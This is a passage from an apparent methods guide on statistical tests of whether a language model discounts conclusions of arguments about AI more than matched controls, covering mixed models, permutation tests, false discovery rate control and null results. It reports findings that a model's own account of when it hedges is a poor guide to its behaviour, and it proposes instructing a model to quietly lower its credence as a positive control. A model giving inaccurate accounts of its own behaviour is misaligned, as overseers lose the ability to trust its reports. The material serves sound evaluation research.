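Messing found much the same in a real case. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, while all effects of the prompt's wording together accounted for under 3%. Asking fewer questions three times each led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on a small pilot study. The main source of error can vary, though. In a safety benchmark where models judged the responses, the largest share, 44%, came from the choice of judge. If a model codes the replies in a walk,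 a pilot should therefore include several coders.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands chatbots recommend, uses a similar calculation to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. For a walk, a pilot with five arguments, two wordings of each and three runs of each wording would take 30 runs. Its estimates would be rough, but they should show whether results vary more between arguments than between runs of the same wording.

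### Subtracting the control

The main result should be the average unexplained discount in the target arguments, which are about the suspect subject, minus the average in their controls. Each target argument should have its own control, as the drone argument is for the METR argument. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* favours such paired comparisons because they cancel out any difficulty that both members of a pair share.

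The simplest analysis uses one number per pair. The tester averages the discount over all runs and wordings of the target argument, then subtracts the same average for its control. In an invented test with 10 pairs, the differences are 0.22, 0.15, 0.30, 0.05, 0.18, 0.25, −0.02, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.15. Their average is 0.16, with a standard error of 0.03. With only 10 pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, from 0.09 to 0.23. The whole interval is above zero, so the model discounts the AI conclusions more than the controls on average, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

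If some runs fail or some arguments have more wordings than others, a mixed model makes better use of the data:

discount = β0 + β1 × target + pair + (pair × target) + wording + error

"Target" is 1 for an argument about AI and 0 for a control, so β0 is the average discount in the controls and β1 is the extra discount for AI. The "pair" term allows for pairs that are harder on both sides. The "pair × target" term lets the extra discount vary from pair to pair. Without it, the model assumes that every pair has the same extra discount, and the interval comes out too narrow. The "wording" term does the same job for the rewordings of each argument. In the statistics program R, the formula is:

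discount ~ target + (1 + target | pair) + (1 | argument:wording)

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives similar code and recommends including terms like "pair × target" unless the program can't fit them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues for mixed models on behalf of NIST, the US standards agency. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a Bayesian version called HiBayES, and says that current practice often ignores how repetitions are grouped by question and questions by subject area.

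The unexplained discount can't be negative. If a model's credence varies around the floor from run to run, its average discount will be slightly positive, because runs above the floor count as zero and don't offset the runs below it. Subtracting the control removes this effect only if the model's credences are about as close to the floor in both arguments. The tester should therefore also compare the plain gap between credence and floor, which can be positive or negative, across the two arguments. If the two comparisons disagree, the extra discount may just be noise close to the floor.

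### Does the same reason keep coming back?

When a model discounts the target arguments, it may give the same reason every time. If its reasons vary, that suggests it is looking for excuses. A permutation test can show whether a reason recurs more often than its base rate predicts. The test repeatedly shuffles the data in a way that wouldn't matter if there were no pattern, then checks how often the shuffled data show a pattern at least as strong as the one in the real data.

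The first test is whether a reason repeats within a run more often than chance would predict. Suppose the ring-road argument is run 20 times and, at each of its four steps, the reason "other places may differ" appears in 10 of the 20 runs. If the replies at different steps were unrelated, about 20 × 0.5⁴ = 1.25 runs would contain the reason at all four steps. Suppose 8 runs do. The tester shuffles the 20 codes for step 1 among the runs, does the same separately for each of the other steps, and counts the runs that now have the reason at every step. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share with a count of 8 or more, which here would be close to zero.

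That result would mean that the replies within a run are linked, probably because the model repeats what it has already written. Four appearances in one transcript should then count as one observation. If the reason had instead appeared at each step in 19 of the 20 runs, that rate alone would lead us to expect about 16 runs with the reason at all four steps. Finding 16 would then mean that the model habitually gives this reason, whatever it has said before.

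To compare subjects, the tester calculates the share of replies to each target argument and to its control that contain the reason. If the subject made no difference, either member of a pair would be equally likely to have the higher share. The tester then swaps the labels "target" and "control" within pairs in every combination, which gives 1,024 combinations for 10 pairs. If the reason is more common in the target in all 10 pairs, only the real labelling gives a difference that large, so the p-value is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

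The tester must swap whole arguments rather than single replies, because repeated runs of the same argument aren't separate cases. The rule for coding reasons within a single argument would count "METR's tasks may differ from real jobs" and "trial flights may differ from real deliveries" as different reasons, because no evidence could settle both. To compare subjects, the tester needs to define a broader category, such as "test conditions may differ from ordinary use", before reading the replies.

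If the tester didn't choose the reason in advance, the test must correct for that, because among 20 reasons one will often look unusual by luck. After every swap, the computer should find the largest difference across all the coded reasons, then compare the real result with these largest differences. This makes the test stricter.

### Why a pattern seen in transcripts needs new ones

Most people will first suspect a pattern while reading transcripts. Those transcripts can't confirm it, because the reader chose the pattern to fit them. If a reader looks for 20 independent patterns, none of them real, and tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The number of patterns a reader has considered is usually unknown, because readers reject many without noticing.

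In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that keeps the two stages apart. It compares a model before and after a change, such as extra training. Both versions answer the same prompts, which the pipeline splits into two separate sets. GPT-5 reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and describes how the versions differ. A second model reads this description and one answer at a time from the second set, without being told which version wrote the answer. It then scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original version. If the description is useful, answers from the original should score higher.

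The pipeline tests many descriptions at once, so it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to limit the share of false ones among those it accepts. The rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold equal to its position in the list × 0.05 / the number of tests. It then accepts every description up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. With 10 tests, a description accepted on its own needs a p-value of at most 0.005, while two accepted together need at most 0.01 each.

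The method found unexpected differences. After researchers edited ten facts in a Llama 3 model, including one about the capital of Albania, the model began to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. For a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality and values, where there was little to find, but about 10 of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete factual sentences.

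A description that passes may still be wrong in some details. Pope and colleagues say only that it helps to tell the two versions apart on prompts of the same kind. They also kept every answer to a prompt in the same set, because near-copies in both sets would let a description pass too easily. For walks, all the runs and rewordings of an argument must likewise stay in the same set as its control. A tester with 16 pairs might read six freely, write down the suspected reason, the coding rule and the expected direction, and only then run the other 10.

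### How often reported patterns are false

Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish an example of a behaviour from a pattern, which is a rule that predicts when the behaviour will occur. They tested five methods in which one model looks for patterns in another and reports them on its own judgement, with no statistical test. The methods ranged from asking the target model about itself to using an "investigator" that kept a research log and chose its next questions based on it. The researchers then tried to reproduce every reported pattern with 100 new queries.

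The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real. Madras and colleagues found rates of 0.4 to 0.95 for these methods. Results varied a lot by task, though, and the investigator averaged 0.27 on text tasks.

One task was to find out when a GPT model answers *without* hedging. A search that relied on the model's own account produced an average of 7.5 patterns, of which fewer than one held up. The investigator also reported an average of 7.5, of which about six held up. So a model's own account of when it hedges is a poor guide to what it does.

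To control the error rate, Madras and colleagues use e-values. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if there is no pattern. It works like a bet that starts with $1 against the claim that nothing is going on, and a large balance is evidence that the claim is false. A tester can turn a p-value into an e-value with this formula:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester fixes beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives 0.5 × 0.01^(−0.5) = 0.5 × 10 = 5.

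The tester can multiply e-values from successive batches of new data, which isn't true of p-values. Three batches with a p-value of 0.01 each have an e-value of 5, giving a total of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A fourth batch with a p-value of 0.5 would have an e-value of 0.71 and lower the total to 88. The tester can look at the total after each batch and decide whether to collect more, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

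The tester then chooses which patterns to report using the eBH rule, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. To report k of the K patterns tested with a false discovery rate of at most α, the tester needs an e-value of at least K / (α × k) for each of the k. With 10 suspected reasons and a rate of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 10 / 0.1 = 100, so 125 is enough, but 25 after two batches isn't. If four reasons had reached 25, the tester could report all four, because the threshold for each would be 10 / (0.1 × 4) = 25.

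The eBH rule is well suited to coded reasons because, unlike the ordinary rule, it stays valid however the tests are related. A short reply that gives one reason has less room for another, so the tests for different reasons aren't independent.

When Madras and colleagues added eBH to the five methods, the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries. This is partly because eBH requires testers to fix the number of tests in advance. A tester who allows for 20 reasons but tests only 10 needs an e-value of 200 for a single finding, instead of 100. The researchers' own method, DISCO, avoids this by counting only the patterns it has tested. But it limits the number of batches for each pattern and, in its standard form, hides the detailed results from the model that chooses what to test next. On the hedging task, DISCO found about 12 patterns, and nearly all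 of them held up.

If all three batches are runs of one argument, an e-value of 125 is strong evidence about that argument but no evidence about others. A claim about AI arguments in general requires new pairs in each batch. A label-swapping test needs at least seven pairs to reach a p-value of 0.01, so three such batches would need 21 pairs.

### What typical results mean

This table assumes that the discount is unexplained and that the tester has confirmed the result on new arguments.

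| Result | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of similar size in all arguments, including controls | General trouble combining claims, or ordinary inconsistency | Add steps that the conclusion needs and see whether the discount grows |
| Discount only in target arguments, in every wording | The subject or the conclusion causes it | Argue for the opposite conclusion. A discount on both sides suggests trained caution, and a discount on one side suggests belief bias or attachment to a starting view |
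| Discount in only one wording | The wording causes it | Look for an ambiguous claim or a phrase that invites doubt, and don't report a pattern about the subject |
| Discount only when the tester announces the conclusion first | Knowing where the argument leads changes the answer | Replace the conclusion with a more plausible one and see whether the discount disappears |
| The same reason in most replies, but no discount | A habit of wording | See whether the reason is as common in the controls |

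If announcing the conclusion leads the model to lower its credence in a step, the minimum credence that the steps support for the conclusion falls too, and there may be no unexplained discount left. That would be Moore's move of doubting a premise because the conclusion is implausible, which can be sound. The fourth row applies only when the model keeps its credences in the steps and still lowers its credence in the conclusion.

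It is easy to conclude by mistake that a model discounts conclusions only in the target arguments, which are about AI. Suppose the average discount, measured as a plain gap that can be negative, is 0.12 in the targets, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.22, and 0.06 in the controls, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. Only the first interval excludes zero. But the difference between the two averages is 0.06, and if they are independent, its interval is about −0.08 to 0.20. That interval includes zero, so the test hasn't shown any difference between the subjects.

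### Reporting that nothing turned up

A test that finds no discount may have been too small to find one. If none of 20 runs shows a discount, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of runs, which gives 15%. If the model discounts the conclusion in one run out of 20 on average, there is a 36% chance that 20 independent runs will all miss it. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

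The report should include the smallest difference from the controls that the test had a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting. This depends on the number of pairs and how much their differences vary. With the variation in the earlier example, it is about 0.09 for 10 pairs and about 0.04 for 40. Kaur asks evaluators to decide before the test what difference they want to be able to detect, because anyone who picks it afterwards can make a null result look more convincing than it is.

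Pope and colleagues make a similar calculation. They measure the chance that an answer from the original model scores higher than one from the changed model, where 50% means the description is useless. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true value of 62%, they need 144 judgements if they test a single description, but 412 per description at the stricter threshold suited to testing 135. Similarly, when a tester tries many reasons, the effect of each must be larger to be detected.

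A report of a null result on a walk might read: "In 10 pairs of arguments, with four wordings of each argument and five runs of each wording, the unexplained discount was 0.02 higher for the AI arguments than for the controls (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). The test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09." This result makes a difference of 0.15 implausible, but a difference of 0.05 is still quite possible. The report should also give the within-argument correlation, the number of failed runs, and the rule for counting a discount, so others can recalculate the result.

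A null result is more convincing if the same test has found the behaviour where it was known to exist. Kaur calls for such positive controls, and says that laboratories often build them but almost never report how often the test succeeds on them. Pope and colleagues instructed a model to take on a particular personality, and their pipeline detected all 36 personalities in every run. A tester could likewise instruct a model to lower its credence in any conclusion about AI by 0.10 while answering the steps normally, then run the whole test on it. The instructed discount should be about as small as the one the tester claims the test can detect, because detecting a discount of 0.50 would be little evidence that the test could detect one of 0.10.
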